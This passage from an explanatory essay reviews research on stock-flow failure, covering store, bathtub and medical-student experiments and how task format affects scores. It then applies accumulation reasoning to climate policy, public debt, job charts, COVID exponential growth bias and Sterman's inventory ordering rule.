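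In the first case, the stock is always twice the net flow, so the two have the same shape. In calculus, the integral of exp(gt) is exp(gt)/g, where g is the growth rate, so adding up an exponential curve only multiplies it by a constant. In the second case, the net flow rises in a straight line while the stock curves upwards. If the doubling in the first case stopped and the net flow stayed at 16, the stock would still climb to 48 and then 64.

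Expecting an output to resemble its input is often sensible in other cases too. Cronin and colleagues point out that people who eat more of certain mushrooms get more ill. They suspect that school mathematics strengthens the habit by giving children many problems in which doubling one quantity doubles another, but they did not test this. Sterman reports that people also match patterns this way when they judge greenhouse gases, where the mistake has consequences for policy.

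### Medical students and business students

Scores differ between universities. On the full-length store problem, 44 per cent of the MIT class identified when the store was fullest, compared with 22 per cent of a small Carnegie Mellon group given the same story. George Mason students, who had a similar 30-minute graph, scored below 20 per cent. Technical training or selective admission may therefore raise scores, but even strong students often answer incorrectly.

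Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010), in *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, asked whether professional knowledge helps. They recruited 180 medical students, who have to learn to keep a patient's fluids in balance, and 180 undergraduates with no medical education. Everyone saw the original store graph with one of six stories, four of them medical. In every group, at least 83 per cent answered each flow question correctly. The scores on the stock questions were as follows.

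| Story | Medical students: highest / lowest (% correct) | Undergraduates: highest / lowest (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Body fluids | 33 / 27 | 3 / 13 |
| Bone tissue | 14 / 7 | 13 / 17 |
| Blood glucose | 6 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Body temperature | 7 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Body weight | 47 / 41 | 30 / 23 |
| People in a store | 69 / 59 | 27 / 27 |
| All stories | 29 / 23 | 13 / 14 |

The medical students did better overall, but much of their lead came from the two general stories, about weight and the store. On bone, glucose and temperature they did no better than the undergraduates. Students who had spent longer in medical school did no better than those who had spent less time there, although the average time was only a year and a half. As in the other studies, the greatest net flow was a popular wrong answer, and 34 per cent of the medical students chose it on each stock question.

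The medical stories may have been a poor test of medical knowledge. The glucose version, for example, presented the production of the hormones glucagon and insulin as the inflow and outflow of blood sugar. Neither hormone is sugar, so a student who knew the physiology had a reason to doubt the intended answer. The two groups also took the test in different ways, the medical students online and the undergraduates on paper, which makes the overall difference between them harder to interpret.

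*Findings From Four Years of Bathtub Dynamics at Higher Management Education Institutions* (Kapmeier, 2004) describes teachers around the world using sketching tasks before a first course in system dynamics. In *Bathtub Dynamics Revisited*, Kapmeier, Happach and Tilebein (2014) tested 39 business students at Reutlingen University in Germany. They marked each student's sketch against a list of criteria, such as whether the stock rises when inflow exceeds outflow, and averaged the results. A student can therefore earn some credit without understanding accumulation, for instance by drawing a line with no sudden jumps.

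On the easier bathtub problem, the Reutlingen students met 47 per cent of the criteria, compared with 83 per cent for the original MIT group and 42 per cent for 154 people Günther Ossimitz had tested. On their version of the sawtooth problem, which described a company's cash flow, they averaged 38 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the MIT group, 48 per cent for Ossimitz's participants and 45 per cent for Kapmeier's earlier students.

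Kapmeier and colleagues also replaced the bathtub in the easier problem with stories more or less related to a business course. Students who read about a firm receiving and losing job applications met 72 per cent of the criteria, while those who read about a car accelerating and braking met 29 per cent. This is only weak evidence that people reason better about stocks in their own field, which would contradict most of the earlier results, because each group had only about a dozen members and neither differed significantly from the students who had the bathtub.

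### A basic error of reasoning

Cronin and colleagues conclude that stock-flow failure is "not an artifact of the task, nor is it easily corrected". They regard it as a basic error of reasoning, like people's persistent trouble with probabilities, and think that many people do not grasp the principle of accumulation at all. The exercise with ten people entering and five leaving supports this for some participants. It is harder to establish for the rest, because almost every experiment gave people the flows and asked them to infer the stock. Two of the three researchers, Cronin and Gonzalez, had suspected in a 2007 paper that the graph drew attention to the flows and away from the stock, and so primed people to make the mistake.

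## Whether the accumulation error lies in the mind or in the task

If people fail these problems because they don't understand accumulation, they should fail however the problem is presented. They should do no better with words or pictures than with graphs, and telling them their answer is wrong should not help them find the right one.

Another possibility is that people understand accumulation but don't use that understanding. A quick answer, such as the moment when arrivals most exceed departures, comes to mind first, and they stop there. If so, they should do better when no tempting wrong answer is available, and some should correct themselves when they have a reason to think again. They should still go wrong, even on a clear problem, if copying the shape of the flow gives the wrong answer.

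The error may instead come from the tasks. If people fail only because a graph is confusing or a question is misleading, almost everyone should solve a clearer version of the same problem, even when the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

A better format should raise scores whether it removes a confusion or a temptation, so a higher score alone doesn't show which one caused the errors. Different people may also fail for different reasons.

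### Problems put in words

Fischer and Degen, in *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, argued that the earlier experiments had not ruled out trouble with graphs as a cause of the error. Nearly everyone could say when the most people entered the store, but that only takes finding the highest point on a line, which requires less skill than drawing a graph. Even in a table or a text, a list of figures prompts people to calculate instead of considering how the two flows relate.

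The study included 277 students and members of the public, aged 18 to 75. Of these, 107 answered one of three multiple-choice problems with no graph and few or no numbers. In the bathtub problem, a leaky tub has been filling for ten minutes and the bather now wants to keep the water level constant. The bather can open the tap a little, leave it alone or close it a little, and 98 per cent correctly chose to close it a little. In the piggy bank problem, 90 per cent knew that savings grow if you take out less than you put in.

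The third problem was harder. Participants were told that carbon dioxide emissions are twice as high as absorption and then fall by 30 per cent, and had to say whether the amount in the atmosphere would rise, fall or stay the same. If absorption is 1 unit, emissions fall from 2 units to 1.4, so the amount keeps rising, and 70 per cent got this right. Someone who expects the stock to follow the inflow will wrongly say that it falls. The same expectation would lead a bather to leave the tap alone, but at most 2 per cent of participants chose that answer to the bathtub problem. The average across all three problems was 86 per cent correct.

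These scores are far higher than guessing would produce and hard to reconcile with the idea that most adults have no notion of accumulation. However, the participants had just answered questions about what happens to the stock when inflow is higher than, lower than or equal to outflow. Nearly everyone got those right, but answering them may have reminded participants of the rule.

Fischer and Degen also gave the same 107 people graph tasks and found an error that has little to do with accumulation. Participants first chose a verbal description of how inflow and outflow must compare for a stock to fall or stay level, then drew their answer. On average, 89 per cent chose correctly, but only 57 per cent drew lines that matched their choice. To keep the number of children in a playground constant, as many must arrive as leave, so the two lines should coincide, but 22 per cent drew them parallel,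 one above the other. Someone who does this may well understand that the flows must be equal and think that parallel lines show it. This is a good reason to distrust tasks in which people sketch flows, though it can't explain failures on the store task, which requires no drawing.

Another 140 participants saw how a stock changed over ten periods and drew the flows that would produce the second half of the curve. In the usual version, which shows the early outflow as a single dot, 16 per cent succeeded. When participants also learned the starting level and saw the early outflow as a line, 40 per cent succeeded, still a minority. The versions also used different stories, such as the members of a club or a squirrel's nuts, so the added information may not explain all of the improvement.

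One change, a graph in which the inflow falls while the stock rises, made no difference. If the usual graph encourages copying because inflow and stock rise together, this one should discourage it, but 15.5 per cent succeeded with it and 17.2 per cent with the usual one. Fischer and Degen had expected an improvement, and they accept that, on graphs at least, people seem to match patterns whether or not the task suggests it. In their paper they attribute the failure "at least partially" to the format, where their earlier conference abstract, *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design*, had said "largely".

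### Why the same text gave such different scores

Cronin and colleagues had also given students the store problem in words, and fewer than half answered each stock question correctly. Their problem was different from the ones that produced the high scores above, so the results may not conflict.

| Problem | Starting level | Periods described | What participants had to find | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
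| Cronin and colleagues: store, as text | Not stated | 12 | Fullest and emptiest minute | 47 and 42 |
| Fischer and Degen: store, as text | Not stated | 12 | Fullest and emptiest minute | 40 |
| Fischer and Degen: store, as text | 32 people | 12 | Fullest and emptiest minute | 80 |
| Fischer and Degen: bathtub | Not stated | None | How to turn the tap | 98 |
| Fischer and Degen: piggy bank | 10 euros | None | How withdrawals must compare with deposits | 90 |
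| Fischer and Degen: carbon dioxide | Not stated | None | Whether the stock rises or falls | 70 |

The two teams used essentially the same text and got about the same result. Words alone did not help, but the score doubled when participants also learned that 32 people were in the store at the beginning. Only 30 people took the text versions, so if the groups were equal in size, 12 of 15 answered correctly with that number and 6 of 15 without it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the experiment needs repeating with more people.

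A starting number plausibly helps because someone who knows it can go through the text adding and subtracting: 33 people after the first minute, 38 after the second, up to 43 and then down to 19 at the end. Without one, they first have to see that it doesn't matter, because ten more people at the start would mean ten more in every minute. Many of Cronin and colleagues' students evidently did not see this, since about a quarter of those who read the text said that nobody could tell when the store was fullest. If a starting number had led all of them to the right answer, the score would have risen from 47 to 72 per cent, which is most of the way to 80.

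The version with 32 people still tests accumulation, since participants have to keep a running total and recognise that it is what they are looking for. A starting number is not enough for everyone. About half the George Mason students could not produce a running total for a store that began empty. Fischer and Degen think the 80 per cent shows that people could calculate the answer from the figures, and they don't claim it as evidence of understanding.

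Their case rests instead on the multiple-choice problems, which they regard as equivalent to the store task because each has one stock, one inflow and one outflow. The problems share that structure but take different work to solve. A person can tell whether a tub is filling by comparing two rates at one moment, but to find when a store is emptiest, they have to compare what it gained over one stretch of time with what it lost over another. Someone can therefore know that a level rises when inflow exceeds outflow and still be unable to say how far it has moved.

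### Changing the questions about the store

In *On the importance of behavioral operational research*, Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen kept the store task but changed its presentation. They define understanding accumulation as knowing how inflow and outflow determine whether a stock rises or falls, and point out that none of the four original questions tests this directly. They also think the task contains several false clues. The two easy questions about flows lead people to look for peaks, and the jagged lines make the largest gaps stand out. The "can't be determined" box suggests that the answer may not exist. Finding when the store held the fewest people is so hard that it may reduce people's confidence in their other answers.

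They tested six new versions in classes at the Helsinki University of Technology. Three left out the questions about peak flows and the box, and began by asking when the number of people in the store rose and when it fell. The other three kept the box and the flow questions. In two of these, participants had to explain to the store's manager in a couple of sentences how to use the graph. Also in two of the three, they did not have to find the minute with the fewest people in the store. The comparison scores come from students in the same class who took the original version.

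| New version | People | Fullest: new / original (% correct) | Emptiest: new / original (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoother lines; rise and fall asked first, in one question | 32 | 88 / 41 | 72 / 24 |
| Original lines; rise and fall asked first, in one question | 63 | 90 / no comparison group | 76 / no comparison group |
| Original lines; rise and fall asked first, in two questions | 113 | 58 / 57 | No significant difference |
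| Written explanation; no emptiest question | 51 | 55 / 44 | Not asked |
| No emptiest question | 52 | 69 / 44 | Not asked |
| Written explanation | 50 | 70 / 44 | 50 / 31 |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence that the error comes from the task. In those groups, 81 and 89 per cent correctly said when the number of people in the store rose and when it fell. Most then also identified the minute when the store was fullest, which is when the rise ends. The opening question pointed people towards that answer, but they still had to work out from the flows in and out when the store was filling.

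The third row is a problem for this account. It has the most participants, and its questionnaire differs from the one in the second row only in splitting the opening question in two. Yet its participants did no better than those given the original. The wording does not explain a drop from 90 to 58 per cent. The second group had no comparison class, so its students may have been unusually good. The first group was small and 93 per cent male, compared with 65 per cent of the students who took the original version alongside it. Men often score higher on these tasks, but Hämäläinen and colleagues analysed men and women separately and report essentially similar results.

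The results of the last three versions are also inconsistent. Asking for an explanation helped, and so did dropping the question about when the store was emptiest, but doing both produced no significant gain. If each change removed a real obstacle, making both should have helped at least as much as making either one. With about 50 people in each group, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

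In the third group, about three-quarters of the students correctly said when the number of people in the store was increasing, but only 58 per cent then found the minute when it was highest. At least one student in six therefore knew how long the store kept filling but gave the wrong minute for when it was fullest. These students had just used the idea of accumulation but didn't apply it to the next question.

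### Pictures in place of lines

Brockhaus, Arnold and colleagues, psychologists at Chemnitz University of Technology, suspected that people mistake a line showing a flow for a line showing an amount. In *Does the modification of the representation format affect stock-flow-thinking?*, they therefore drew each minute's flow as an amount. One version used a row of tubs to show how much water entered and left each minute. Another used rows of figures to show how many passengers got on and off a bus. Participants answered by marking the level in a row of empty tubs or shading boxes for the passengers on board. A comparison group had line graphs and an empty diagram.

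The 90 students each attempted three problems, worth 6 points in total. After adjusting for sex and subject of study, students shown the tubs scored 2.5 points more than those shown line graphs, and students shown the bus scored 2.2 points more. Men did much better than women with line graphs, but the difference almost disappeared with pictures, which suggests that part of the usual sex gap comes from the graphs.

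All the students then solved two more problems, presented as line graphs. Those who had worked with pictures had produced correct running totals a few minutes earlier, but they did not carry the method over and did no better than the others.

The pictures may not explain all of the improvement. Brockhaus and colleagues also changed the answer sheet to a row of empty tubs, which leads people to work out the level one minute at a time. The table in Cronin and colleagues' experiment also gave separate figures for each minute, but it had no place to write the running total, and it did not help. In a follow-up, *Using pictograms improves the understanding of Stock-Flow Systems*, Brockhaus and Sedlmeier found a smaller benefit on somewhat different problems, and even with pictures participants solved at most about half of them.

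### Peaks, areas and the whole graph

To learn how people reach their answers, Korzilius and colleagues (2014) asked 50 people to talk through the store task as they solved it. Most of them concentrated on the peaks and the differences between the peaks, according to Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017) in *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*. Talking did not seem to change the result, since Röder notes in *The Attempt to Boost Stock Flow Performance* that the 50 who talked did no better or worse than 65 others who worked in writing.

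Aşık and Doğança Küçük (2021), in *Metacognition in action as a possible explanation for stock-flow failure*, recorded 40 students on a selective course for mathematics teachers in Istanbul. Eight planned to use only one of the flows, and 21 planned to use the difference between the two at a given moment. Eleven planned to add up the differences or compare the areas between the lines, and nine of those solved the problem. One successful student began with the peaks, remarked "I am just focusing on the extremes", and then realised that the differences had to be added up. Such second thoughts were rare, and only two of the 40 fully checked their answers.

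Six students answered all four questions correctly at first. The researchers told the rest only that they were wrong, and eight more then succeeded. Nobody explained the idea to those eight, so they must have had it available. The other 26 still did not find the answer. Thinking harder from the start may also help some people. Aşık and Doğança Küçük describe an online experiment with 400 people in which Lakeh and Ghaffarzadegan first gave some participants a task meant to encourage analytical thinking. More people then solved the store problem.

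Fischer and Gonzalez (2013), in *Seeing the forest for the trees predicts accumulation decisions*, thought that the usual questions draw attention to details when people need to see the whole pattern. They gave 148 Americans the graph with two sets of questions. On the usual set, 20 per cent correctly identified the minute with the most people in the store and 16 per cent the minute with the fewest. For the new set, participants judged whether more people entered or left in minutes 1 to 14 and in minutes 14 to 30, and whether the number in the store was increasing, decreasing or stable in each period. On these questions, 57 per cent were right about the first period and 77 per cent about the second. Confidence correlated with accuracy on the new questions (r = 0.37) but not on the usual ones.

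The new questions are much easier because they show where the lines cross and offer three choices. They test little more than the rule that a stock rises when more comes in than goes out. Yet 43 per cent of participants did not say that the store was filling during the first period, even though they had just compared the flows over that period. By contrast, 98 per cent of Fischer and Degen's participants knew how to turn the tap. Those participants had no graph, so the graph may still have caused difficulty here, but the new questions no longer involved finding a peak.

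Fischer and Gonzalez also tried to change how people looked at the graph. Some participants first described the overall shape of several American states on a map, while others described where the capital was or named something typical of the state. Among participants who then answered the usual questions first, 24 per cent of those who had described shapes found the fullest minute, against 12 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Fischer and Gonzalez reported a clearer benefit in 2016. People who naturally attend to overall shapes also did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.21).

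People can see which area on the store graph is larger, but they don't see that it stands for people who have entered or left. Gonzalez and colleagues drew 18 versions of the graph, moving the point where the lines cross and making one area two, three or four times as large as the other. In all of them the store filled and then emptied. When 957 people recruited online were asked which area was larger, about 98 per cent of their answers were correct. Then they took the store task, and 18 per cent knew when the store was fullest and 13 per cent when it was emptiest. Neither the shape of the graph nor a person's accuracy in judging areas made any detectable difference to how well they did on the store task.

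Of those who were wrong about the fullest minute, 38 per cent chose the minute with the greatest net inflow, 13 per cent chose the minute with the most arrivals, and 33 per cent said that nobody could tell. The experiment did not vary the wording of the questions, so it does not test that part of the Finnish team's argument.

Mathematical training seems to help somewhat. Qi and Gonzalez linked mathematical knowledge to performance in 2015, and science students did better than others in the first Chemnitz experiment. Röder found no connection with school mathematics grades, but she tested only 20 people. They earned 69.5 per cent of the points for sketching how a stock changed, while only 35 per cent could say when a hotel was fullest and emptiest. The two scores are not directly comparable because the sketches earned partial credit. Seven of the ten men and none of the ten women solved the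 hotel problem, but the sample is too small to explain this large gap.

### How much the task explains

Most adults know that a tub fills when more water comes in than goes out, at least when asked in words. A complete lack of the concept therefore can't explain the error in general, though it may explain it for a minority, such as the George Mason students who could not produce a running total.

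The format lowers scores. It accounts for the parallel lines and probably for many of the responses that the answer could not be determined. But making the problem clearer has not reliably removed the error. The largest of the Finnish groups did no better with the new questions, the pictures helped less in the second Chemnitz experiment, and 30 per cent of people got a short verbal problem wrong in which emissions fell but the stock still rose.

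For stock-flow tasks, the best-supported explanation is that most people partly understand accumulation but often don't apply it. They know which way a stock will move when asked directly. When they have to realise for themselves that they must add up the flows over time, many base their answer on a feature of the flows instead. This explanation fits the students who knew when the store was filling but not when it was fullest, those who corrected themselves on hearing that they were wrong, and those who succeeded with pictures and then failed with lines. The 44 per cent who found the fullest minute at MIT therefore measures how many people use the idea without prompting, which is fewer than the number who have it.

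## Judgements about climate, public debt and epidemics

Voters and officials have to judge greenhouse gases, public debt and epidemics, all of which involve quantities that accumulate. If they make the same mistakes as people trying to work out when a department store is fullest, they may support policies that cannot have the effect they expect.

### Carbon dioxide and the case for waiting

The carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a stock, which emissions increase and the land and oceans reduce. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) asked graduate students at MIT to draw the emissions path that would stabilise the concentration. Emissions were about twice the rate of removal, so unless removal increased, emissions would have to fall by about half to stop the concentration rising. Most of the students believed that the concentration could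 stabilise while emissions stayed above removal throughout. Sterman and Booth Sweeney compare this to believing that a bathtub will never overflow even though it fills faster than it drains. The students' belief violates the conservation of matter, because carbon dioxide that is emitted but not removed stays in the atmosphere.

Many people think greenhouse gas concentrations would level off if emissions stopped rising, according to *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, a study of a climate negotiation game. They seem to be using the correlation heuristic, assuming that concentrations follow the same pattern as emissions.

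Surveys at the time found that most Americans considered climate change a serious risk but thought large cuts in emissions could wait for more evidence of harm. Waiting is risky because people can't quickly reverse the damage once they see it. Suppose removal from the atmosphere stays at 1 unit a year and emissions start at 2. If emissions fall by 0.1 units every year starting now, they match removal in the tenth year, by which time the atmosphere has gained 4.5 units. If everyone waits ten years and then makes the same cuts, it gains 14.5 units. The extra 10 units remain until emissions fall below removal, and the climate takes further time to respond.

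Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggest that low public support for cutting emissions may be due more to this misunderstanding than to uncertainty about the harm or to temporal discounting. This is plausible, because someone who thinks a small cut will stabilise the concentration has less reason to hurry. But students' errors on a drawing task don't establish that the people who make this mistake are the ones who prefer to wait to cut emissions.

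People may also understand accumulation better than a single drawing suggests. In *Knowing how and knowing when*, Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019) gave 214 people on an open online course several problems about accumulation. Scores differed greatly between problems that looked very similar. Sterner and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowing the principles of accumulation from knowing when to use them, which participants often didn't. Evidence from the store and bathtub problems also suggests that many people understand accumulation but don't apply what they know.

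### The same figures as a stock or as a flow

If a government that owes 1,000 billion dollars runs yearly deficits of 100, 80, 60 and then 40 billion, its deficit falls every year but its debt rises to 1,280 billion. A chart of either would be accurate, so a minister and an opponent could each choose the one that supports their case.

In *Judgments Based on Stocks and Flows*, Spiller, Reinholtz and Maglio tested whether people's opinions change when the same data are shown as a stock or as a flow. They used figures for private-sector jobs in the United States from 2007 to 2013. Half of the 100 participants saw the total number of jobs each month (the stock), and the other half saw how many jobs the economy had gained or lost each month (the net flow). During 2009, Barack Obama's first year as president, the economy was losing jobs more and more slowly, so the line for total jobs fell while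 the line for the monthly change rose.

Participants rated Obama's effect on the economy that year from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference. The average was 4.84 among those who saw the monthly change and 3.32 among those who saw the total. Sixty-six per cent of the first group and 24 per cent of the second said he had made the economy better. The second group also thought the recovery had begun seven months later than the first group did.

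Most participants read the charts correctly. When the chart showed the total number of jobs, 90 per cent could tell to within a few months when the number began to increase, and 82 per cent could when it showed the monthly change. People do much worse on the store problem, probably because they have to combine arrivals and departures themselves.

A second experiment, with 200 people, found a similar difference of 1.5 points, larger than the 1.2-point gap between self-described conservatives and liberals. Spiller and colleagues also showed these participants the figures only up to January 2009, when losses were getting worse, and asked them to forecast a year ahead. People who saw the monthly change expected it to keep worsening, and their forecasts implied an average loss of 918,000 jobs a month. Those who saw the total expected it to keep falling, which implied a loss of only 296,000 a month.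 Yet the two groups were about equally gloomy about the economy they had forecast.

Charts of the total can make people more optimistic as well as more pessimistic. In 2010 the economy gained jobs at a steady rate, so the total rose while the monthly change stayed flat. In a third experiment, 80 per cent of people who saw the total said that the economy had improved that year, against 58 per cent of those who saw the monthly change. In each case people seem to have judged by the direction of the line they saw.

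This is a different problem from stock-flow failure, because participants did not have to work out one quantity from the other. In a later experiment, misunderstanding the data explained only part of the effect. It is also harder to say who was wrong, because an economy that is losing jobs more slowly is getting worse by one measure and better by another. Spiller and colleagues do not claim that either chart leads to the right opinion. If the choice of chart can change people's opinions of a president, it could also affect how they judge a government's debt.

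### When the stock feeds its own inflow

So far the inflow has not depended on the stock. With debt it does, because the interest due each year is a percentage of what the government already owes. If the government pays none of that interest and borrows for nothing else, then

S(t) = S(t−1) × (1 + g)

where g is the interest rate. At 5 per cent, a debt of 1,000 billion dollars grows by 50 billion in the first year and 52.5 billion in the second, and doubles in a little over 14 years.

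An epidemic can grow in the same way in its early stages, because the more people are infected, the more others they infect. The United States had about 25,000 confirmed coronavirus infections on 22 March 2020 and about 50,000 three days later. The table compares the totals if infections keep doubling every three days with the totals someone would expect by adding 25,000 every three days.

| Date | Total if it doubles | Total if it grows in a straight line |
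|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 28 March | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| 31 March | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 April | 400,000 | 125,000 |
| 6 April | 800,000 | 150,000 |
| 9 April | 1,600,000 | 175,000 |

The straight-line guess is a quarter too low after three days and almost nine-tenths too low after fifteen. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to see exponential growth as closer to a straight line than it is. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* traces research on it to the 1970s and notes that even people with advanced mathematical education show it. A person who draws a straight line assumes that the inflow will stay constant, when it is growing with the stock. This mistake differs from the correlation heuristic, which happens to give the right shape for exponential growth.

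People sometimes expect case numbers to accelerate rather than rise in a straight line. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, showed people from 43 countries three weeks of real case numbers from two unnamed countries and paid them extra for accurate forecasts of the next two weeks. In the later phase of the outbreaks, the average number of cases was 17,450 in the fourth week and 55,934 in the fifth. The median forecasts, 9,500 and 18,000, curved upwards but much too gently.

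Living through a worse outbreak did not seem to reduce the bias. Participants in countries with more than 1,000 cases showed more bias than those in countries with fewer than 100. People who saw the figures as plain numbers showed less bias than those who saw a graph. A table had not helped students find when the store was fullest, but that task required them to combine two flows, while here participants could see the total multiply from week to week.

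### Correcting guesses about the coronavirus

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three experiments with Americans recruited online in the second half of March 2020. Participants first guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7 per cent. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, and guessed higher numbers for the early days.

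In the second experiment, half the participants read a short warning that many people wrongly think cases increase at a steady pace, when the number was in fact doubling every three days. Their guesses about the past week were closer to the real curve, though still imperfect, and they supported social distancing more than the others (p = 0.019). But they had also learned an alarming fact that the comparison group had not, so the extra support may not have come only from a better grasp of exponential growth.

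The third experiment avoided this problem by telling everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. All participants then estimated the number of cases 15 days later, but half of them first made four estimates at three-day intervals. Their final estimates were 173 per cent higher than those of the other half, and they again supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly (p = 0.024). Lammers and colleagues found that the higher estimates statistically accounted for the greater support.

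In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the third experiment with 124 politics students in Germany in November 2020. The students had recently studied mathematics at school and had heard months of news about exponential growth, so the bias should have been weaker. They received the two American figures in the table above and estimated the number of infections on 9 April. Half were also advised to double the number every three days and could write down the steps. Their estimates were on average 142 per cent higher than those of the other half.

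The effect on policy preferences was less consistent. The students who had help were more in favour of limits on social contact (p = 0.037 or 0.013, depending on the test), but not significantly more in favour of closing restaurants, requiring masks or teaching partly online. One significant result out of four is weak evidence, although with about 60 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed small effects. Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the American data and suspect that 10 to 15 per cent of those participants did not read the questions properly or answered at random. Such answers would have pushed the estimates upwards.

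*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports that earlier attempts to teach people about exponential growth had mixed results, but that changing the question can help. People underestimate how many cases a measure such as distancing prevents, but the median participant correctly judged how much time it gains. The time gained is easier to calculate. Suppose distancing lengthens the doubling time from three days to six. Cases then take 30 days instead of 15 to grow from 50,000 to 1.6 million, which is twice as long. To find how many cases distancing prevents by day 15, a person has to calculate the number of cases with and without it, then subtract about 283,000 from 1.6 million.

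### Whether people who misjudge growth want different policies

These experiments suggest that correcting a forecast can change an opinion, at least for a few minutes. They do not show that people's understanding of growth explains why they differ over policy in everyday life. Banerjee and colleagues found that people whose forecasts were more biased reported following fewer safety measures, were more tolerant of others who broke the rules and were more satisfied with their government's response. But this is a correlation, and other differences between careful and careless participants could have produced it.

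A larger set of surveys, reported in *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic* (Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues, 2020), found almost no connection. The surveys covered 3,614 people in the United States, 1,500 in China, 991 in Chile and 775 in Italy. Participants were told about a person with flu in a city of a million people who infects two others on the first day, after which each infected person infects two more per day. They then chose how long it would take for everyone to catch it. Between 13 and 22 per cent in each country chose three weeks, which the researchers counted as correct. The most common answer everywhere except Italy was two months.

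The question is flawed. Three weeks is right if each person infects two others on one day only, so that new cases double daily. If everyone keeps infecting two more people every day, as the wording implies, the total triples daily and passes a million on the thirteenth day, which makes two weeks the right answer. Even if both answers count as correct, the share of correct answers does not exceed about 31 per cent in any country.

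Participants also said how likely they were to voluntarily wear a mask, avoid crowds, keep their children home from school and avoid hospitals. These intentions varied little with their answers to the flu question, though there were exceptions in both directions. In China, people who thought the flu would take a year or more to spread were less willing to avoid crowds, while in Italy those who chose two or three weeks were less willing to wear a mask. Because Podkul and colleagues compared people across all the answers, the flaw in the question can't explain the weak connection. How worried people were about the virus predicted their intentions much better. Women, for example, were less likely than men to answer "three weeks" but more willing to take precautions.

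Other evidence suggests that people who reason better are not necessarily more cautious. Banerjee and colleagues cite work by Pennycook and others in which people who scored higher on tests of thinking held fewer false beliefs about the virus, but did not consistently see it as riskier or intend to change their behaviour more.

The findings may differ because the studies measured different things. Podkul and colleagues tested a general skill, with a question that deliberately avoided the coronavirus. A person who can't do that calculation may still hear from a doctor or the news that cases are rising fast, and act on it. Lammers and colleagues changed what people believed about the coronavirus and asked for their views immediately afterwards. A mistaken forecast probably matters most when someone has little other information.

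The same could be true of climate policy. A voter may want rapid cuts in emissions because they trust climate scientists, or oppose them because of the cost, without thinking about how carbon dioxide accumulates. A wrong drawing therefore shows that a person could be misled about what a policy will achieve, but it is weak evidence of which policy they prefer.

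## Why ignoring actions under way causes oscillation

A manager can judge the current stock correctly and still lose control of it by forgetting what is already on order. The impatient diner makes this mistake only once, because the extra plates leave no reason to order again. But in a shop, customers gradually buy up the surplus, a new shortage appears, and the manager over-orders again. A simple ordering rule shows when these swings die out and when they grow.

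### Sterman's ordering rule

In the rule that Sterman proposed, a manager sets each period's order like this:

order = max(0, expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line))

Expected demand is the manager's forecast of how much customers will take. Ordering that amount replaces what leaves and keeps the stock constant. The term in the inner brackets is the gap the manager sees, and α is the fraction of that gap they try to close each period. The supply-line weight β is the share of the goods on order that they take into account. The maximum keeps the order from falling below zero, because Sterman treats cancelling an order as a separate decision.

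The target includes whatever part of the supply line the manager counts, so it equals the desired stock plus β times the desired supply line. Suppose the retailer who sells 1,000 widgets a week and waits six weeks for delivery wants 2,000 on the shelf but has 1,600. The usual 6,000 are on order, and α is 0.5. If β is 1, the target is 8,000 and the retailer has 7,600 on the shelf and on order, so the gap is 400 and the retailer orders 1,200. If β is 0, the target is 2,000, but the gap is still 400 and the order is still 1,200.

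A week later, the two retailers order different amounts. The shelf still holds 1,600 widgets, because only old orders have arrived, but 6,200 are now on order. The retailer who counts those (β = 1) sees a gap of 200 and orders 1,100. The one who ignores them (β = 0) sees the same gap of 400 as before and orders 1,200 again, because an order doesn't affect his decisions until it arrives. The first retailer avoids ordering the same widget twice because he treats a widget on order as closing the gap as much as one on the shelf.

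The rule rests on what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called anchoring and adjustment. People estimating an unknown quantity often start from a number they know, the anchor, and then adjust it to allow for other things. Demand is a convenient anchor because it is easy to see and fairly steady. In Sterman's account, managers order more than usual when the shelf is empty and less when it is full, without necessarily working out the formula. He expected β to lie between 0 and 1, since goods on order are less noticeable than goods on the shelf and do not add directly to a manager's costs.

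### What a delay does when β is 0

To see the effect of the delay alone, suppose that demand is constant, that the manager forecasts it correctly, and that orders can fall as far below demand as the rule requires. Let e(t) be the gap between the target and the stock in period t. With β = 0, the manager orders demand plus α × e(t). Customers take an amount equal to demand, so only the extra part changes the stock. If orders arrive L periods late, then

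e(t+1) = e(t) − α × e(t−L)

When L is 0, an order arrives before the next check, and each period multiplies the gap by 1 − α. When L is larger, each delivery corrects the gap from L periods earlier, so deliveries ordered during a shortage keep arriving after it has ended.

The table shows a stock that suddenly falls 4 units short, with L = 3 and α = 0.5. A negative gap is a surplus. The figures for β = 1/3 and β = 1 come from the full rule and are rounded to one decimal place.

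| Period | Gap, β = 0 | Gap, β = 1/3 | Gap, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 6 | −2 | −1.1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | −4 | −2.2 | 0.3 |
| 8 | −5 | −2.5 | 0.1 |
| 9 | −5 | −2.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | −4 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 11 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
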